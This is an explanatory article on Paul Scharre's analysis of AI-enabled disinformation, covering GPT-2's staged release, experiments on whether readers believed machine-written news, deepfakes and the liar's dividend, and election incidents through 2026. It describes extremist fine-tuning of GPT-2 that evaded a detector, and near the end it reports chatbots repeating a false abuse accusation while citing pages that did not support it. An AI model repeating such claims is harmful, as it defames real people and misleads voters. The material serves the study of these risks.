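# Paul Scharre on GPT-2, deepfakes and AI-enabled disinformation

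## Scharre's account of AI and power, and the place of disinformation in it

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about artificial intelligence and war. Since 2018 he has also written and spoken about the narrower problem that governments and others can use AI programs to write false news and imitate a person's face or voice at very little cost. His main examples are GPT-2, a text-writing program that OpenAI released with unusual caution in 2019, and deepfake videos.

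Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape opinion in a target population. Both are much older than AI.

Scharre came to the subject through robots. According to TIME, he was in Iraq with the Army Rangers in 2007 when his unit found a roadside bomb, and the disposal team sent out a small robot instead of the technician in a heavy suit he had expected. Later, at the Pentagon, he led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. In 2013 he left for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs, where he is now executive vice president. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) covers AI as a whole, including disinformation.

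### The argument of the book

Scharre bases his thesis on a comparison with the industrial revolution. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he said that countries rose and fell by how fast they industrialised. The measures of power also changed, as coal and steel output began to count and oil became worth going to war over. He expects something similar from AI, though he called this "a hypothesis". If it holds, he thinks the equivalents of coal and steel will be data, computing power, talent and institutions. He deliberately leaves out algorithms because they are too hard to control for anyone to keep an advantage in them.

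Scharre rejects the common view that China must win on data because it has more people and less privacy. When he spoke to CFR in 2023, Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. He gave the United States a commanding lead in computing power because it, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. He also saw an American advantage in talent. By his figures, more than half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who take a doctorate there stay.

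Institutions, by which Scharre means the organisations that turn a technology into something useful, are harder to count. His example is the aeroplane. Americans invented it but had no meaningful advantage from it by the Second World War. Britain had the same technology as the United States and Japan but fell behind in flying aircraft off ships because of infighting in its military. Scharre has since put even more weight on institutions. In October 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that American labs' lead over Chinese ones was effectively negligible for society at large, and that how well each country adopts AI would matter more.

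The other half of the thesis is political. Half of the world's billion surveillance cameras are in China, and some 80 countries have bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology. Scharre is more troubled by the export of the laws and norms that go with the cameras. In NPR's *When it comes to the dangers of AI, surveillance poses more risk* (2023), he said that over 30 countries had taken part in Chinese training on subjects such as information management and cyberspace law, and that many had afterwards passed laws modelled on China's. He thought democracies had no competing model to offer because governments, the public and the press were still debating what it should be. He considers it urgent to stay ahead because a country that leads in the technology has more say in the norms for its use. He told WashU, the news site of his old university, that he meant the book as a "blueprint"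 for keeping that lead.

Scharre gives disinformation its own part of the book. The four battlegrounds take up only the first of eight parts. The fourth part, "Truth", contains four of the book's 35 chapters: "Disinformation", "Synthetic Reality", "Transformation" and "Bot Wars". It comes directly after "Repression", whose chapters include "Sharp Eyes" and "Panopticon", so the book moves from surveillance of a population to what that population can believe. The methods behind disinformation are machine-written text, faked faces and voices, and the bots and feeds that spread them.

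### How the machines write, forge and spread

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers have it predict each next word in books, web pages and news stories, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, according to how far off each prediction was. To write, the program uses the text so far to give every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every fragment of a word) a probability of coming next. It picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The minister resigned over", the likely candidates might include "allegations", and the program can go on to produce a plausible scandal about a minister who is still in office. No step in this process checks facts. Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen* transcript attributes ChatGPT's factual blunders to the way it generates words by how likely they are,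 not by whether they are true. This is a defect for an honest user, but a propagandist can tolerate it and produce the thousandth version of a story as easily as the first. GPT-2 could already produce a convincing-sounding news article in seconds, according to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them. Anyone can then download the model and run it outside the developer's control, and no one can recall the copies. A staged release is a compromise in which the developer publishes progressively larger versions of the model and watches for misuse along the way.

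Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or a still image that shows a person saying or doing something that did not happen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains deepfakes through generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other. One generates images of faces, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training adjusts both networks based on the results, so both improve, ideally until the second can do no better than guess. To put a politician's face on an actor, software first learns from many pictures how that face looks from different angles and with different expressions, then draws it over the actor's face frame by frame. In voice cloning, a model similarly learns a speaker's pitch, timbre and rhythm from recordings, then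 reads out any text in that voice.

Detection uses technical methods to tell synthetic media from authentic recordings, but a forger who obtains a good detector can train against it. Provenance, a verifiable record of a piece of media's origin and edits, avoids this problem by starting from genuine media.

A forgery also needs an audience, which bots, automated accounts that pose as people, can help it reach. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a report by Scharre and five colleagues, gives an estimate that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of Twitter's population. According to the report, they are mainly used to make a subject look important, since people tend to give more weight to what they see more often. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of a platform sees next, have a wider reach than bots. They promote what they predict the user will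 favour, which can include incendiary material because it draws clicks.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how these programs weigh one post against another. CNAS's summary of *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) lists AI systems "subtly controlling information with secret algorithms" among the book's subjects, and Scharre made the same complaint about social media platforms to 80,000 Hours. TikTok makes this a question about states. In that interview and the one with CFR, he named TikTok as an exception among Chinese companies, most of which have struggled to win users abroad. He was talking about data, but the app also decides what its foreign users watch, so anyone who can pressure the company can influence what they see without forging anything.

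### The warning of 2018

Scharre's concern predates the book and, slightly, the CNAS report. In February 2018 he co-wrote a study of the malicious uses of AI with Brundage, Avin and 23 others. Two of his co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then worked at OpenAI, which faced the problem in practice a year later. In March, in CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018), he cited Russian Twitter bots and the Islamic State's homemade drones as examples of harm that people had already done with very simple technology.

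The July 2018 report is the fullest early statement of Scharre's account, but it has six authors, so no sentence in it can safely be attributed to him alone. CNAS judged that fake audio and video still looked and sounded wrong even to untrained people, but would likely be able to fool them in less than five years, or before the summer of 2023. It also judged that experts and their detection software might be able to spot fakes for only a few more years.

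The section "The End of Truth" uses Watergate to show what would be lost if recordings could easily be faked. President Nixon kept enough support in the Senate to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting. That support collapsed when the Oval Office tapes came out and people could hear him approving a cover-up. The tapes were convincing because nobody at the time could have forged them. In a world with easy voice cloning, a president could say that the tape was fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist. Scharre and his co-authors did not use the term there, but their example illustrates it clearly. They thought a technical record of provenance might help, but doubted that it would mature in time.

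The report, published seven months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, barely covers faked written text. It lists audio, images and video as things AI could fake. It discusses language software mostly as a way to read an audience's mood and aim messages at it, along with bots that mimic real people in political arguments.

### Who gains when nobody agrees on what happened

The 2018 CNAS report connects disinformation to great-power rivalry, the subject of Scharre's book, through its effect on democracy. Citizens of a democracy need shared facts to argue from, and CNAS expected that if recordings could no longer settle disputes, people would fall back on factional news sources, each with its own version of reality. An authoritarian government has less to lose because it never let its citizens settle the facts among themselves. The report cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates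 about 448 million social media comments a year. That work takes many people, and AI removes the need for them. Small groups inside or outside government could then have outsize political influence, which the report warns could lead to new forms of authoritarianism. One might add that a foreign rival gains from confusion about the facts even if nobody believes its version of events.

This is a reasonable argument, but it fits the rest of Scharre's thesis less neatly than its place in the book suggests. The four battlegrounds are about scarce things, while forgery takes few resources. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, wrote that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of the other side's leaders, and CSET points to domestic groups and a disinformation-for-hire industry that spans borders. A country could lead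 the world in chips and talent and still have no protection from any of these actors. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, in a remark about drones, that AI software spreads quickly and helps weaker actors most, and this seems to apply at least as strongly to forgery. The state-against-state framing looks much stronger for platforms, where size and data do decide who has influence, than for forgeries.

Scharre does not think that democracies are bound to lose. He told 80,000 Hours that authoritarian systems are brittle because they depend on the top leadership being right, and gave China's zero-Covid policy as an example. He said the messy give and take of open societies probably leads to better outcomes in the long run. The 2018 report left open whether a cacophony of information would end in tribalism or in some convergence on the truth.

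### How high he ranks it

Scharre ranks other dangers of AI above disinformation. When NPR asked him in 2023 about the immediate threat from AI, he said it was what people might do with the technology, and immediately cited China's repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The claim that surveillance poses "more risk than anything" comes from NPR's headline, and he did not say it on air. He mentioned censorship as part of what China teaches other governments, but did not mention deepfakes. Speaking to TIME, he raised the danger of accidents, above all with AI in weapons, and admitted that this was a minority view among national security people.

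More than halfway through his interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs well over two and a half hours, Scharre says that "the scary stuff" is biological weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks, not really autonomous weapons or drone swarms. In the same answer, he briefly mentions the manipulation of social media. This answer is a better guide to his priorities than the interview's opening clip about wars too fast for humans to stop, since producers choose such clips and the host, Luisa Rodriguez, had asked about war first.

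Scharre comes closest to the theme of "Truth" when Rodriguez asks whether automated armies could help a small group seize power. He is not sure how that would work, and he worries more that a few people, or an AI system, might gain control of a powerful corporation and, through it, of what the public reads and hears. He says that plotters in the twentieth century took over the radio station, and that today they would want the social media platforms or the AI systems that people increasingly get their information from. He adds that even the companies that build these systems cannot fully explain their biases. Because culture and politics are "downstream of information flows", he argues, anyone who can steer those flows does not need "some sort of 20th-century-style coup with the tanks". This scenario does not involve forged recordings.

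## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and machine-written propaganda

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it. Seven people signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), including Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written a 2018 study with Scharre. That study had recommended that AI researchers let the risk of misuse influence their priorities and norms, and OpenAI was now trying this in public.

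GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. As a simple test of quality, OpenAI chose pages that someone had linked to on Reddit, a discussion site, where the link had earned at least three points from other users. The program continued whatever opening it received in the same style, and it was not trained specifically to write news.

The best-known sample starts with two sentences written by a human, about a scientist who finds a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and learns that they speak perfect English. RStudio's *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* (2019) reprints GPT-2's continuation. GPT-2 added details that weren't in the prompt, naming the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" and introducing Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz who was exploring the mountains with companions. A named expert with a university post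 makes a story look like reporting. But GPT-2 also gave each unicorn four horns and described the herd as both new to science and part of a mystery almost two centuries old.

The sample took ten attempts, according to *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. Some outputs repeated themselves or changed the subject abruptly, and a few described fires burning under water.

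OpenAI listed four uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It worried more generally that such programs, together with fake images, audio and video, would make disinformation cheaper. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, but wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to talk.

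On the day of the announcement, Brundage, Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell explained their thinking in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld models and code before. He said that openly giving misuse as the reason was new, and that OpenAI hoped to set a norm for other laboratories. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawnmower maker that begins its publicity by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil.

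### Nine months of releases

OpenAI first described the process as a staged release in May, when it published the second model. The full sequence ran as follows.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; private access to the larger models for partners |
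| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In their 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues sorted possible abusers of GPT-2 into three groups: people with little skill or money, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded teams with long-term aims, such as those that work for states. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no misuse in public forums and no sign of anyone writing code for it. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press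 coverage of GPT-2 had prompted it. They concluded that the less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had assumed.

That is only modestly reassuring, because state-backed teams had the best means and motives for using GPT-2 and, by OpenAI's account, were the hardest to observe. Solaiman and colleagues also knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

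Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, an outside partner, showed that a determined group could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned four versions, training each further on a small collection of white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist texts, and each produced propaganda consistent with its ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but hardly ever flagged human writing. An investigator would therefore have good reason to suspect a language model even if the detector flagged only one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts.

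OpenAI's own detector was right about 95 percent of the time on text from the largest model. OpenAI had said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. On a social network, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts would flag 50,000 of every million. Accuracy also fell on texts shorter than about 70 words, which include many social media posts. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to rely heavily on metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

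### What readers believed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and Miles McCain produced the most useful early evidence on how readers respond to machine-written text. They published their experiment in *Foreign Affairs*, and Majalla reprinted it as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They took the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had the publicly available GPT-2 continue it 20 times, and picked the three most convincing versions. Each of 500 survey respondents then read the real opening, followed by either one of these three versions or the rest of the real article.

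Of the people who read the real article, 83 percent found it credible, compared with 72 percent for the most credible of the three fakes and 58 percent for the least credible. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the rate for the least credible fake did not differ significantly.

Kreps and McCain concluded, "Large-scale synthesized disinformation is now possible", which goes somewhat further than their experiment showed. Every respondent first read two paragraphs of genuine *Times* reporting, which lent credibility to the text that followed. A person also had to discard 17 of the 20 texts, which limits the scale. Kreps and McCain defended both choices as realistic, since a propagandist would write the false opening by hand and discard the nonsense.

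Their follow-up dealt with the second problem by replacing the human editor with a script that removed obvious errors. Readers now scored the texts out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Many respondents noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Making the model more accurate would therefore help a propagandist less than one might expect.

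OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. But the increase was small only in comparison with a model that OpenAI had released in August, and a laboratory that publishes in small enough steps can justify every release this way.

In 2021 CSET tested GPT-3, GPT-2's more powerful successor, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed little human help to write many short variations on a theme such as climate change denial. It could also rewrite news articles to fit a chosen slant and imitate the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. In one survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The respondents answered straight after reading, so the result is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. CSET expected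 GPT-3 to assist human propagandists without replacing all of them.

Scharre's clearest statement on the subject dates from March 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition* (Scott and Iyengar, 2023), an article in *Foreign Policy*, reports his view that Beijing would probably use AI for propaganda. "They're basically fake news generators," he said, and could produce it "at speed and scale that may not be possible with people." The experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3 support this claim about cost and quantity fairly well. He did not say that readers would change their minds. He also told *Foreign Policy* that Chinese companies would struggle to offer such programs without offending the censors, so the technology also gives the government more to censor.

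### The dispute over withholding the model

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes a field divided over whether the staged release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, wrote the day after the announcement that academics' reactions had been mostly negative, and that some alleged media hype. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he set out a case for release because he thought that side had received too little careful thought, but he did not claim to know the right answer.

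The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then informs the public. EFF argued that fake news has no maker who could repair it, and that society has to be told because society itself is vulnerable. It also complained that OpenAI had set no date or plan for a full release. That complaint was fair in February, and OpenAI partly answered it in May by adopting staged release.

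Withholding a model also makes it harder for outsiders to study. A well-funded laboratory can train its own copy, but a university group often cannot and needs the developer's permission to study the original. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing could harm researchers with little computing power. Their contracts with partners had also required extensive negotiation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The GPT-2 process had no such separation between the developer and outside researchers, since Kreps, McCain and the Middlebury researchers co-wrote OpenAI's own report.

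Other groups soon replicated GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. By November, when OpenAI released its own model, larger ones were already public, and it went ahead mainly to complete its test of staged release. Because of the Brown model, OpenAI's nine-month delay had kept this level of ability out of public hands for only about six months.

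*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the purpose of the delay as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only continue sustainably if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release. Other organizations followed OpenAI's example, at least for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a program that wrote and detected fake news, in stages. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, kept some of its models private. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms* called the resulting debate the most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance in 2019.

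A staged release also works only while the developer keeps control of the files. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, gives a later example in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

Scharre's remarks to CFR in 2023 suggest that he would not expect delay alone to achieve much. He said AI technology spreads so fast that China was in many cases only a few months behind breakthroughs such as ChatGPT. On that estimate, a laboratory that repeated OpenAI's nine-month staged release in 2023 could often have expected a Chinese equivalent to appear before the release was complete.

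### What propagandists have done with language models

The predicted surge in machine-written propaganda was slow to arrive. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, found that synthetic media had very little impact on the 2020 US election. Perhaps the only notable incident was a fake persona with an AI-generated face, used in a campaign against Joe Biden's son. In January 2023, researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which drew on a workshop of 30 experts. They called their task "inherently speculative". According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, they expected more groups to run influence operations and more of them to hire outside firms.

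GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, fits that forecast well. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents indicating that the company uses generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An episode of the Lawfare podcast discusses its "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas to match them. The system does part of the work of choosing an audience, which a person had to do when using GPT-2 to write an article.

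There is less agreement on volume. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes states and other groups using AI to mass-produce content and spread it through bots. It adds that chatbots occasionally link users to material from foreign information operations, so a propagandist can now reach people who never see the original post. But Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that they had not flooded the site. They behaved more like humans and used AI for images and translation, apparently to stand out from other machine-made material and avoid the platform's bot detection. The company identified the accounts with its own machine learning models, a method that will tend to miss the best disguised ones. Still, if this finding is right, Scharre's "speed and scale" is a better description of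 what the technology allows than of what the more careful operators on X want from it.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives examples of both. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to mass-produce articles, which is more or less what OpenAI feared in 2019. Propagandists for the Iranian state used Claude for staff work, which was not on OpenAI's list. It helped them write the guiding principles of their operations, and they used it when planning the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader.

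This gives some support to the blogger Peter McCluskey's complaint that Scharre did not seem willing to extrapolate recent progress and imagine AI doing jobs it could not yet do. In his review of *Four Battlegrounds*, McCluskey does credit Scharre with making no claims that AI had disproved by the time the book came out. McCluskey was thinking mainly of war. In propaganda, machines could already write in 2023, and their newer uses are planning campaigns and managing personas. Scharre's remark to *Foreign Policy* covers writing but not these newer uses.

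DiResta regards it as unresolved whether foreign influence campaigns change people's opinions. The best evidence that language models can persuade comes from conversations. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation, discusses research in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by answering people with evidence. These results are hard to apply to an ordinary influence operation, because someone who talks politics with a chatbot is paying much closer attention than someone scrolling past a stranger's post.

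Counting changed minds may also be the wrong way to measure propaganda's effect. Kreps and McCain wrote for Brookings in 2020 that most readers do not necessarily change their views when they meet misinformation. They added that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran much of the 2016 campaign aimed at Americans, had tried to harden existing views instead. They thought a propagandist would be more likely to use GPT-2 to imitate fringe sites such as *InfoWars* than the *Times*, or to produce so much noise that citizens stopped listening. An experiment that measures how many people switch sides after reading one article would not detect hardened views or citizens who had stopped listening.

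## Deepfakes and the loss of trust in recorded evidence

In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama seemed to warn that "our enemies can make it look like anyone is saying anything" and then to insult Donald Trump with a swear word. According to Euronews (2018), the screen split to reveal the actor and director Jordan Peele doing his impression of Obama. The New Daily (2018) reported that the clip took 56 hours and a video effects professional to make.

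The stunt brought deepfakes to wide attention, according to *Misinformation woes could multiply with 'deepfake' videos* (Lever, 2019). Agence France-Presse published the article 17 days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Scharre told Lever that someone would almost inevitably use deepfakes in upcoming elections. He said they could smear a candidate or let people deny events that a camera had recorded. Once believable fakes circulate, he said, "people can choose to believe whatever version or narrative that they want".

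Scharre's forecast was fairly modest. He predicted that people would use deepfakes, but not that the fakes would decide anything. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron went further in the same article, writing that a well-timed deepfake could tip an election or set off violence in a tense city.

### Believing a fake and disbelieving a recording

A successful smear of a candidate leaves viewers with a false belief, whereas a successful denial of a genuine video makes them give up a true one and requires no forgery. Harris (2022) adds in *Real Fakes*, following the philosopher Regina Rini, that a politician who can dismiss footage as fake has less reason to avoid lying.

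Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. The tactic predates public awareness of deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister called pictures of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos", and an American mayor called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. The paper's most serious example is from Gabon, where a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped bring about a failed coup in January 2019.

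In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis explains why such denials become more plausible. He argues that deepfakes reduce how much information a video carries, and compares them to harmless king snakes whose colouring resembles that of venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, the pattern gives a predator weaker evidence that a snake is venomous. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports the argument that video used to be good evidence partly because it was expensive to fake.

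In a hypothetical case, a voter hears a rumour that a senator took a bribe and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is true. If the rumour is true, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of the bribe will surface. If it is false, any convincing video must be fake, and the chance of one appearing depends on how easy fakes are to make.

| | Fakes are rare | Fakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|
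| Chance of a convincing video if the senator took the bribe | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a convincing video if he did not | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that he took it, once a video has appeared | 98% | 53% |
| Information the video carries | 3.3 bits | 2.4 bits |

The third row comes from Bayes' rule. When fakes are rare, the chance that the bribe happened and a video surfaced is 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. The chance that it did not happen and someone faked a video is 0.90 × 0.001, or 0.0009. Dividing 0.05 by the sum of the two gives a 98 percent chance that the bribe happened, given the video. When fakes are more common, the chance of no bribe and a faked video rises to 0.045, and the 98 percent drops to 53 percent. Fallis measures information by how far a signal shifts a probability, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The video multiplies the voter's original 10 percent by 9.8 in the first case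 and by 5.3 in the second, and the last row gives the base-2 logarithms of those multipliers.

The video may be genuine in both columns, but in the second, a sensible voter who makes no mistake is still left with close to even odds that it is real. The senator can exploit that doubt by calling the video a fake.

Harris argues that a video of this particular senator can lose value as evidence even if nobody has faked one, because it is enough that someone probably would. This also explains why some videos lose more value than others. Anyone could fake a politician saying a platitude, but hardly anyone has a reason to, so a video of a platitude is still good evidence. Videos of bribes, slurs and atrocities lose the most value, and those are the ones that matter for holding people to account.

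Other philosophers think Fallis exaggerates the danger. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, also draws on animal signalling and accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but argues that the threat could still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, points to the long history of doctored photographs and to the social norms for making and using recordings.

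The voter in the table's example knows nothing about where the video came from. If a television crew with a reputation to lose had filmed it, the norms would bring the chance of a fake back down towards 0.1 percent and restore most of the lost information. Fallis's argument is therefore much stronger for an anonymous clip on social media than for recordings in general.

### Does the liar's dividend exist?

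Schiff and colleagues published the first experimental evidence on this question in the *American Political Science Review*. They ran five survey experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each respondent learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most respondents read about it, and 3,467 watched the video. In the two studies that compared text with video, the texts were transcripts of the clips.

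In four of the five studies, respondents then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that the story was false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. Another blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

Both versions worked when the scandal was reported in text. Combining the studies, Schiff and colleagues found that the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Even people from the other party became somewhat less opposed.

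The denials mostly failed against video. Three of the four tests found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, from November 2022, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

This finding counts against the Watergate example in the 2018 CNAS report, which supposed that a modern president could call the tape a fake. The evidence suggests that denying the newspaper stories would work better. But the experiments ended in 2022, and video may have become easier to deny since then. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in the first study to 8 percent in the November 2022 study, the only one in which denying a video worked. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing awareness of deepfakes as one explanation. Another is that the later study ran just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. Fallis's argument predicts that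 denials of video will work better as more people learn how easy video is to fake, but one result is not enough to show whether this is happening.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from fakes. One of the studies compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial. The appeal raised support more than an apology did, but its advantage over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Liars may therefore have gained much the same benefit from plain denials long before fake news was a concern.

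The evidence partly supports Scharre's phrase about people choosing what to believe. The denials raised support for the politician even in studies that found no significant drop in belief in the scandal, which would fit with supporters accepting a convenient excuse. However, when Schiff and colleagues asked a clearer question, the share who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. They found no loss of trust in the media compared with when the politician stayed silent, but a single denial is a weak test because the fear is that trust will erode after years of denials.

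### Elections from 2020 to 2026

Scharre's forecast did badly at first. In the 2020 US election "the deepfakes did not come", as Helmus wrote in the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022). Good ones were still expensive. A well-known series of fake Tom Cruise videos from 2021 required two months of training the software, a pair of graphics processors costing over $5,000 each, and a skilled impersonator. Meanwhile, someone had made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seem drunk by slowing down an ordinary video, which went viral among people already receptive to it.

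In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video rejecting it. He could reach the whole country within hours, and a surrender would have contradicted everything he had said since the invasion began. In the table's terms, viewers started from a probability far below 10 percent.

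By 2024 deepfakes were a routine part of American campaigning. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) lists robocalls that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote, and images of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. The consultant behind the calls faced criminal charges and a large fine. During the same campaign, Trump made the kind of denial Scharre had described when he falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake.

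In 2025, a deepfake showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. She won the election. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that the head of Britain's Electoral Commission thinks a similar video there would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's victory neither supports nor refutes his view, because a fake can lose a candidate votes without changing the result.

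Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a case from Texas in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers and had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

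A fake whistleblower is harder to rebut than a deepfake of a public figure such as Obama. Zelensky and Connolly could each expose a forgery by appearing in person and saying the opposite. Talarico could only deny what a stranger had said about him, and his denial proved little because a guilty man would also deny it.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots repeated the false accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview did too, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt blames what researchers call a data void, a period in which a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident.

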